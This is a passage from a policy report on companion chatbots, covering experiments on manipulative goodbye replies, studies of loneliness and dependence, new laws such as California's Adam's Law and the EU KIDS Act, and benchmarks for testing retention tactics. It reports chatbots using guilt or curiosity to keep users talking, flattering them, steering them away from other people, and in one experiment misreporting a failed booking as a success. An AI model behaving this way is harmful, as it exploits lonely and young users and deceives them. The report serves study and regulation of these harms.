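The "one more thing" reply increased the time people spent in the conversation by about one standard deviation, more than twice the size of the best-known near-miss result. It was just as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It worked by making people curious, and they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who got a neutral reply. It also did not make them more inclined to give up the app, so a company that relied on complaints or cancellations to detect manipulation would probably miss it.

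But the extra time was short, averaging about 80 seconds at most. Among those who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. The experiments did not test whether people came back the next day.

### Which companies optimise for engagement

Chai tuned its chatbot for retention in 2023, and its own researchers published the method and results. By this report's definition, OpenAI did the same if the four employees are right that return visits helped it choose the April 2025 update. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on users' ratings and considered usage patterns before releases, and it reportedly set a target for daily users. None of this shows that OpenAI has trained a model to maximise the time users spend with it.

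PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.ai are suspected, but not proven, to have been tuned for retention. The apps earned money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gave the companies behind them a motive, and their replies to goodbyes are what one would expect from engagement optimisation. But a model trained on romantic fiction might also produce clingy lines without any reward for retention. On some of these apps users create the characters, so a possessive reply may be what a character's creator intended.

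The goodbye test is a poor guide to how a company trains its model. Chai, the one company known to have trained a reward model for engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five. Perhaps its users disliked such replies and asked for new ones, which would have trained the reward model to avoid them. But Flourish's rate of zero shows that a companion can let people leave without an argument.

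### Loneliness and dependence

The largest experiment on wellbeing covered here is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

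On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialised very slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused these changes.

The comparison between voices is more informative about design. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. The adjustment weakens the comparison, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. The advantages also faded among those who talked longest.

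With the same adjustment for time, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people deeply involved in online games did better than lonely people who played casually, so heavy use does not always mean harm.

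The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk with a chatbot for hours. Most participants had also never used a companion chatbot. Because the study required daily use, it could not test whether a design makes people come back.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), covered ordinary use. It used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, and collected 4,076 survey replies. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Even among the heavy users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

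In a preliminary sample, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. Part of that difference is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak, since the trial did not find voice users more dependent overall.

Personal use extends beyond a small group if it includes asking for advice. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on a leaked document. According to that report, nearly half of the life-advice chats concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the advice could inflame emotions. Asking how to answer a text message does not amount to depending on a chatbot, but such requests give a sycophantic model many chances to take the user's side.

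There is also evidence that AI companions help users. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Fraser and colleagues conclude from research on users that companions often complement human relationships rather than replace them, and that people usually know they are not talking to a person. A user can feel relief and also become dependent, since feeling better after talking to a chatbot is a good reason to do it again.

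### Severe distress

The most serious reports concern people who became delusional or suicidal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine people were hospitalised and three died. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

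These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of the people counted would have been ill anyway. Fraser and colleagues, who favour stronger regulation, accept that the reported tragedies do not establish a general causal link. They treat the tragedies as warnings of how harm could occur, for example when a chatbot reinforces a delusion and nothing interrupts the conversation. That mechanism is plausible, and it would be more likely with a model that training has made more agreeable.

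### How this compares with the evidence on gambling

Gambling research has stronger evidence about users' feelings and beliefs than chatbot research does. Gambling researchers could compare players' estimates of their wins with the actual number, but conversations seldom provide such a clear standard. The nearest equivalent to a loss disguised as a win is the failed booking that Williams's chatbot reported as a success, but the people it deceived were simulated. De Freitas and colleagues showed that a single message can provoke curiosity or anger in real people, but these are feelings rather than mistaken beliefs.

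The evidence on length of use is better for chatbots than for gambling machines. Chai randomly assigned thousands of real customers to different systems and followed them for a month, whereas most near-miss experiments counted a few extra spins in a laboratory. Gambling companies could run similar trials, and may have done so privately. However, Chai tested a complete scoring system, so we cannot tell from its results which kinds of reply brought people back. Gambling researchers have isolated particular features but struggled to show that these prolong play.

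The evidence that gaming machines cause disorder is weak, and the evidence for chatbots is weaker. Gambling disorder is an established diagnosis, and researchers could observe what happened when Norway removed its slot machines. For chatbots, Fang and colleagues had to rely on questionnaires about dependence and problematic use, and average scores were near the bottom of both scales at the first measurement. The heaviest users of both products report the most problems, but researchers have not established how much of this the products cause.

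## What do the laws on companion chatbots already require?

Lawmakers began regulating companion chatbots before researchers had established how much harm the chatbots cause. The first laws mostly require that a chatbot disclose that it is a machine and that its operator have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Newer laws also restrict designs that keep people talking, mainly for children. None of the American or European laws in the table requires a regulator to approve a chatbot before its release.

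| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | National authorities |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Attorney General |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | People injured by a violation |
| Australia's online safety codes | Cover companion chatbots since March 2026 | eSafety Commissioner |
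| Connecticut's SB 5 | Companion rules start on 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, for the duties owed to all users |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Starts on 1 January 2027, most duties on 1 July | Public prosecutors; children harmed by some violations, or their parents |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Authorities that supervise the AI Act |

### Disclosure, breaks and crises

California requires a notice that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person could be misled. New York requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a company whose companion chatbot could pass for a person must either keep a notice on the screen throughout or give one at the start of each day's first conversation, then every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

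Few users will talk long enough to see a second notice. In the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Most people also already know they are talking to a machine. The reminders may matter more to someone in the middle of a delusion, when nothing else interrupts the conversation. But the casino message left almost 99% of long sessions running, which is a reason to expect little effect.

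SB 243 added three duties that operators owe to users they know to be minors. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's guide to the newer statute of the same name, these are disclosure, a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. The newer statute repeals all three. The repeal has no delayed starting date, but the replacement duties begin only on 1 July 2027, so as written the two statutes leave a six-month gap in which neither set of duties applies.

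The crisis procedures cover the most serious cases. SB 243 bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have published a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to a crisis line. Connecticut will require "evidence-based methods" for detecting a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and another referral if the user raises the subject again. Under Adam's Law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat to a child's life must alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. None of these provisions sets a minimum success rate, so a company could have a protocol that often fails to recognise suicidal messages.

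### Age checks

Most of the stricter duties apply only when the user is a child, so a company has to know which users are children. Connecticut's rules for minors apply when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Adam's Law lets operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

A phone's operating system will usually supply an age bracket to an app, but the age of someone using a web browser is harder to determine. Eichen and Leong expect California's Attorney General to set the standard for browser users, and the proposed rules would accept facial age estimation or an identity document but not a user's own statement of their age. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation.

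Operators can avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding children. They would then have to check ages and publish how they do it, but the safety assessment, audits and design rules would not apply. Excluding children may be cheaper for a company with few young customers.

### Bans on designs that foster dependence

The enacted text of Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains the most detailed list of forbidden retention tactics in any of these laws. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

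- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- simulating romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context.

The list covers sycophancy as well as companionship, but it has gaps. A chatbot that answers a child's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" breaks at least one of these rules. In De Freitas's experiment, the reply that kept people in the conversation longest was the promise of "one more thing". A chatbot that made this promise to a child would not be claiming to have feelings or openly discouraging the child from leaving. A court might still treat the reply as discouraging a break, but the company could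 reasonably argue that it was just conversation.

The law also changes children's default settings. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations will be off, sessions will be limited to one hour, and total use of an operator's companion chatbots will be limited to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. The time limits will mainly affect heavy users, while turning off notifications removes one way of bringing a child back. The penalty for a negligent violation can reach $5,000 per affected child, so a company that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe $50 million.

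According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, Connecticut's list for minors includes manipulative techniques intended to extend engagement, such as isolating a user from family or fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence". The Act's shared definitions for its companion rules do not cover that phrase. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes a version of the bill that drew directly on the psychology of slot machines. It banned companies from using variable-ratio reinforcement, in which rewards arrive after an unpredictable number of actions, to maximise engagement time. Any chatbot's replies vary in quality, so a company's purpose would be hard to prove without its internal records.

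Some behaviour is easier to define. The American consumer group Public Citizen has drafted a *Model State Law* that restricts "companionship nudging", meaning messages that prompt users to return for emotional support or company. An inspector can count those messages without first deciding whether anyone has become dependent.

### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would restrict what a chatbot's design does to children over time. It is not law. The European Parliament and the member states must first agree on a text, and they may change it. The proposal focuses mainly on social media, where children under 15 could no longer open accounts on their own, but Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots.

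Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". According to Galissaire (2026) in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, these duties would apply unless the provider established through age assurance that the user is over 18.

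Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, found no EU framework specifically for AI companions, though several general laws may apply. The closest is Article 5 of the AI Act. It bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, but only if the practice materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that keeps a child talking for an extra minute every evening would rarely meet this test of harm. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls the Act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

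Roeingh gives an example of what Article 14 could cover. A companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, promises always to be there, and suggests coming back whenever the child feels misunderstood. Each message is kind by itself, but over several months they could lead the child to turn to the chatbot before anyone else.

It is hard to decide when attachment has become dependence. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14 is narrower and does not ban emotional engagement, so a child could still confide in a chatbot and find comfort in it. Roeingh sees a grey area when the chatbot acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the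 child away from other people, and notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

Nevada's old rule on near misses had the opposite weakness, because it banned one technique but allowed others with a similar effect. Article 14 targets the effect, so a company could not avoid it by changing technique. But a regulator would have to predict which designs make children dependent, and the research cannot yet support precise predictions. The Commission combined the two approaches for social media and video platforms in Article 9, which bans designs likely to encourage compulsive use and names several, including autoplay, endless feeds and penalties for not returning. A similar list for chatbots would give companies and inspectors something definite to check.

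Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly cover training, where much of a chatbot's agreeable behaviour originates. A company could apparently still reward its model for retaining users, provided the finished product was not likely to create dependence. This leaves engineers free to choose their methods, but it is far easier to prove from a company's records that it trained a chatbot to bring users back than to prove that children became dependent on it.

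### Forgetting earlier conversations

Article 14 would also stop a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations. The Commission reasons that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. The restriction resembles Ontario's ban on letting a player's history influence a gaming machine's results, although a chatbot would still adapt to everything the child wrote in the current conversation.

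Limiting memory could also make it harder for a chatbot to single out susceptible users, as the chatbot in Williams's experiment did, though a long conversation may still reveal who is susceptible.

Losing access to past conversations can also be dangerous. If a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night, a chatbot without that conversation may misinterpret a vague remark this morning. The proposal therefore makes an exception where reusing a conversation is necessary for safety. A chatbot that helps with homework is also less useful without a record of which kinds of problem a pupil finds hard.

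Adam's Law is more flexible. A parent can switch memory on, and the definition of memory excludes information needed for safety or for a user's preferences, including in education. Users aged 16 and 17 may return to a stored conversation as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. They could still keep one conversation going for months, and it could become as personal as a profile.

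### Assessment and monitoring

The KIDS Act would require providers to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it and to monitor it afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. An app can have many users and very few employees, so some of the companion services that most need monitoring could be exempt. If a chatbot is part of a social network, video platform or game, the company would not be allowed to switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

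Galissaire reports that the existing AI Act authorities would supervise compliance with these duties, while other authorities would supervise social networks and app stores. The EU would not need a new agency, but a chatbot inside a social network could have two sets of supervisors.

From July 2027, Adam's Law also requires a risk assessment before release. The operator must describe its methods and summarise its evaluations of harms, including physical, financial and severe psychological harm. It must also reduce the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It does not have to send the assessment to the state or wait for permission.

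The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as an update that materially changes a chatbot's "functionality or performance". A company might avoid a new assessment by describing a change like OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 as an adjustment of tone. British gambling companies also classify their own updates, but an annual audit checks their decisions.

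China has come closer to requiring approval. Since 2023 it has required many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, mainly to control illegal and politically sensitive content. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services, which added duties aimed at reducing dependence. Providers would have had to remind users to pause after two hours and intervene at signs of addiction. Companion services would have had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, which would rule out every manipulative goodbye in De Freitas's experiment. The draft also required providers to submit a security assessment when they launched such a service or passed one million registered users.

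### Outside audit

Of the American and European laws in the table, only Adam's Law has a detailed system of outside audits. Operators must have a first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. A chatbot released after that date needs an audit before release, and so does a substantial modification if the operator's own assessment finds that it increases the risk to children.

This audit still falls far short of the testing a gaming machine undergoes. The auditor examines whether the company has adopted policies and controls that comply with the law and whether it follows them. The report must describe the tests behind the company's safety measures, but the auditor does not have to repeat those tests or talk to the chatbot. A bad report does not in itself block the release.

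The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Adam's Law bans financial ties between the company and its auditor, forbids making payment depend on the result and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. If AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027, a version of the audit section without these provisions applies instead. Neither version provides for random assignment of auditors or repeat checks, which were central to the reform that worked in Gujarat.

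Legislators weakened the scheme before passing it. An earlier version included annual audits (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*). The Attorney General would have set eligibility and independence rules for auditors (California Legislature, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*). Auditors would also have sent their reports directly to the Attorney General, who would have published an annual account of them, according to the successive versions collected by CalMatters. In the final law, the operator sends a summary, and the Attorney General can ask for the report itself only "for cause". Business groups had opposed the bill unless it was amended, though they called it a step in the right direction in their letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026).

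Until 2032, the audits apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. This covers the companies whose general chatbots reach the most children, but not the smaller companies that specialise in companion chatbots, where the evidence of engagement optimisation is strongest.

Some proposals would go further. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, would require independent audits nationally, and a bill from two House Democrats would make developers regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence, Whitford (2026) reported. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supports the proposal but asks for its protections to be "independently verified".

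### Regulation by lawsuit

American families have also sought to hold chatbot companies liable in court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Langvardt had seen speech protection as the main obstacle to regulating addictive software. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, have brought a similar case against OpenAI.

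Product liability law fits this kind of claim because the family does not have to show that the company broke a rule about chatbots. In a typical design-defect case, the family argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous, that a safer design was feasible and that the defect caused the harm. The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero has applied this theory to AI companions. A company that could have ended a conversation about suicide, or let users leave without an argument, would struggle to claim that no safer design existed. Causation is harder to prove because many of these users were already unwell.

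A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents about training and retention, which few regulators can demand in advance. But a lawsuit begins after someone has been hurt, and a settlement usually leaves the legal question undecided and the documents private. What claimants recover also depends on the company's ability to pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and people with claims against an insolvent company often recover only part of what they are owed.

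Regulators can also use consumer protection law. In January 2025 three advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the companion app Replika used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence. That September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Such orders are used to gather information and are not findings that a company broke the law.

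Adam's Law sets fixed duties and lets a child harmed by a breach of its design or crisis rules sue for actual damages. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Earlier versions also allowed punitive damages.

### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, considers much of this legislation misguided. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for ITIF, argues that many bills copy ineffective remedies from social media regulation, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills and fears that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. ITIF prefers transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

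Complying with different state laws is a burden, but states can reduce it. California accepts risk assessments and audits prepared for similar laws elsewhere, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age checks to satisfy California and Colorado. Gambling regulators know well that few people use optional limits, and parental controls have the same weakness. Adam's Law keeps the controls but makes the protective setting the default, so children are covered even if their parents do nothing.

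Broad design rules could also lead companies to shut children out. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that Connecticut's law may function as a ban on chatbots for minors, because developers cannot reliably prevent a language model from producing certain outputs. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill over the same concern, although that bill defined companion chatbots much more narrowly. However, Connecticut requires only preventive measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", which gives a careful company a defence but also lets the industry influence how strict the rule is.

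Other critics think lawmakers are regulating the wrong products. The UK government announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, replies that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT, and use it as a confidant rather than a partner. California avoids this problem by basing its rules on what a chatbot can do, but those rules also cover general assistants that most people use for practical tasks.

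The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, recommends regulating design features rather than content, with independent oversight and a review of each law's effects after it is enacted. A review of Adam's Law would need to compare how children used chatbots before and after July 2027, but the law does not require companies to publish figures on that use.

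## Can a laboratory test a chatbot for retention tactics?

Companies that must assess whether a chatbot fosters dependence have no agreed figure to report. Gaming laboratories report a machine's return to player, which they can calculate because the PAR sheet gives the probability and prize of every result. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a set of rates showing how often it does particular things in particular situations. Laboratories could measure these rates now, and existing tests already separate better models from worse ones. It is much harder to show that a tactic is absent, or that months of use will do no harm.

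### What to measure

Five properties would cover most of the tactics that worry researchers and legislators.

| Property | What the laboratory counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to stay | Replies that use guilt, curiosity, demands or threats to delay a user who is leaving, or that ignore the goodbye | Goodbyes |
| Sycophancy | Replies that endorse a claim or action that independent judges consider wrong | Cases with such a verdict |
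| Discouraging human contact | Replies that present the chatbot as better than other people, or steer the user away from them without good reason | Conversations about loneliness or conflict |
| Unprompted restarts | Messages and notifications that the user did not ask for | Days without use |
| Sensitivity to the user | Change in the other rates when the same request comes with a personal history or signs of distress | Matched pairs of conversations |

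For the first property, a laboratory could repeat the goodbye test by De Freitas and colleagues, who sorted manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies. Hints about something the user would miss appeared in 16%, but kept people longest in the experiment. A laboratory should report each tactic separately, because a company could halve its total by removing less effective tactics and keeping the most effective one. It should also try to delete the chatbot's memories, because *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, treats deletion as part of "ease of exit".

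Sycophancy can be measured only in cases that someone has already judged. Researchers often use posts from a Reddit forum whose readers decide whether the writer behaved badly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which, in 42% of cases, models affirmed behaviour the forum had condemned. The forum can be wrong, but its verdict does not come from the chatbot or its maker. A general score for warmth would be a poor substitute because it rewards the sycophancy that a good companion should resist, as *CompanionBench* (2026) points out.

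A chatbot can discourage human contact subtly. In one test conversation, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash told a simulated user who felt unheard by a sister that it was a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It had also said it lacked human empathy, so a laboratory that checked only for that disclosure would have passed it. Graders also need context, because advising someone to avoid a violent partner is not a retention tactic.

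To test whether a chatbot restarts conversations unprompted, a laboratory has to test the whole app. It could open 100 accounts, leave them idle for a month with notifications on, and count the messages they receive.

### Three ways to run the test

The simplest method is to send scripted prompts and grade the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and collected one reply per prompt from each model. On average, 77% of replies to the relevant prompts showed what the paper calls user retention, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy appeared in 13%. All these models are now old. The retention figure is also not comparable with the 37% of goodbyes that companion apps answered with manipulation, because *DarkBench* counted attempts to foster a sense of friendship, in reply to prompts written to provoke them.

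A second method starts from messages that real people sent. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations for opening messages likely to draw out any of nine behaviours, including flattery and offering the chatbot as a replacement for people. The team then used language models to write variations on real messages, which made up two-thirds of the final 969. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks. Nineteen months earlier, its predecessor Grok 3 had failed 67.3%, so companies can change this behaviour quickly. More capable models did not always do better, and giving a model more time to reason made no difference.

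These percentages do not apply to ordinary conversations. The filters kept 1,047 of about 1.4 million English openings before the researchers removed near-duplicates, and the test included a check only if an older model had failed it. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but a regulator could not multiply 13.8% by the number of Grok's conversations to estimate how many users encounter these behaviours.

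In the third method, a language model plays the user over several turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, covering 809 measures and ten models. The simulated user had a personality, a goal and planned moves, such as objecting to the chatbot's advice at the third turn. The exchange about the sister comes from this benchmark. Models avoided soliciting further contact in 1.7% of the relevant conversations, and avoided encouraging social isolation in 23.3%.

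Each measure had only six conversations per model, or 60 in all, so 1.7% is a single conversation. The simulated users were also trying to provoke failures, and reviewers judged that most of them applied significant or extreme pressure. In a small check, the share of failures was 39.8% with the instruction to provoke and 35.9% without it, a difference that could be chance. The result is good evidence that current models readily invite people back, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do so in normal use.

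The same caution applies to the comparison by age. Chatbots undermined the user's other relationships 6.7 percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults, but with 30 conversations per age group, that is a difference of two conversations.

### How reliable are the graders?

All three benchmarks use language models as graders because paying people to read tens of thousands of replies would cost too much. Huang and colleagues compared their main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, with human annotators. It agreed with the annotators 87% of the time, while they agreed with each other 89% of the time.

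Graders did worse on "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that prolong the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. In a second comparison, with 20 replies for each behaviour, pairs of humans agreed about hooks in 95% of cases. Claude agreed with the humans in 82.5% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 57.5%, which is not much better than chance. Across the whole benchmark, Claude found hooks in 49.3% of the replies checked for them and GPT-5.4 in 79.3%. One possible reason for the disagreement is that chatbots often end with an offer such as "Shall I draft the email?", which could be a hook or a service.

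The verdict on hooks also changed in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers paraphrased a user's message without changing its meaning.

The table gives the share of all checks that five models failed according to each grader.

| Model tested | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 18.9% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.0% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
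| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.2% | 28.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.4% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but their failure rates differ between graders. If a regulator allowed a failure rate of up to 30%, Claude Opus 5.5 would fail with GPT-5.4 as the grader and pass with the other two. A standard would therefore have to name the grader and its version, much as gaming standards name the statistical tests for random numbers. Graders may also favour their own company's models. Kran and colleagues found signs of this when a Gemini model graded how far Gemini models promoted their maker's products.

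Human graders are not always a reliable standard either. In ImpactBench, the automated grader matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases, but on four measures that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. The two people who graded the goodbye replies agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because a plea to stay is easier to recognise than vague encouragement. They had also devised the categories themselves, so other graders might agree less.

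### When a tactic never appears

Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 independent conversations and a tactic never appears. If its true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For any large number of conversations n:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 conversations, p is about 0.1%. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations could therefore use the tactic 100,000 times.

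| Test conversations without a case | Highest plausible rate | Cases in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The wellness app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but its true rate of manipulative replies could still be as high as 1.5%. A model that passed a measure in all six ImpactBench conversations could still fail it up to 39% of the time. Even low rates matter because so many people use these products. Fraser and colleagues point out that OpenAI's reported rate of 0.15% for signs of suicidal thinking or intent amounts to more than a million conversations a week.

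The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If a laboratory ran 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the chatbot behaved the same way every time in a given scenario, the 3,000 conversations would provide only as much evidence as 100. The highest plausible rate would then be 3%.

An average can also hide a tactic that the chatbot uses only on certain people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful choices in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 60 with such users. Even if the tactic appeared in none of those 60, the chatbot could still be using it in nearly 5% of its conversations with that group. A laboratory can address this by running a separate test of 3,000 conversations with vulnerable users.

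Grading errors make the problem worse. A grader that misses a fifth of real cases raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.125%. False alarms have a larger effect. If a tactic occurs in 0.1% of conversations and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 3,000 conversations will produce about three real cases and 150 false ones. People can read 153 transcripts, so the grader is still useful for finding candidates, but its raw count would be about 50 times too high.

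### Why nobody can list every conversation

Gaming laboratories avoid this sampling problem by calculating from a complete list of a game's results. Suppose a chatbot's user could choose from only 100 messages at each turn. Six turns would allow a trillion sequences, nearly 4,000 times the number of results in Lobstermania, even before counting the chatbot's possible replies.

More computing power would not solve the problem, because the laboratory would also need to know how often people send each message, and nobody sets those odds in advance as a slot machine's designer does. Someone would still have to judge whether a reply is manipulative. A reviewer also cannot find the tactic by reading the program, as one could with Universal's second decision on near misses, because a chatbot's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training.

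### Months of use in six turns

Most tests are far too short to show how a relationship develops. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tests the safety of companions with 100 prompts and a single exchange for each. Huang and colleagues continued some of their conversations with a simulated user, and within three more exchanges the models failed 46% of the checks they had passed in their first reply. In a separate test on longer real conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 14th of 16 models, though it had been among the best on opening messages.

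Suppose one reply in 500 discourages the user from seeing friends. About 1% of six-turn tests would contain such a reply. Someone who receives 20 replies a day would see one every 25 days, or about seven in six months. Counting replies cannot show whether seven such remarks would harm that particular person. Roeingh's example of a chatbot that misses a lonely child is even harder to test for, since no single message in it would fail. Surveys can follow people for longer, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less human contact and lower wellbeing, but a survey cannot establish which came first.

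Simulated users also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point scale of resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, while real people scored 92.7. The gap may be wider for lonely or distressed users, whose behaviour is harder to imitate than that of someone changing a booking.

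Reviewers rated 81% of sampled ImpactBench conversations as somewhat or very realistic. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) argues that judging dialogues one at a time can miss patterns across the whole set. For example, each simulated user might be believable even though none of them writes at three in the morning or sends the same question 40 times. The paper proposes giving simulated users the same tasks as real ones and comparing the two sets of conversations.

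### Testing a chatbot that remembers

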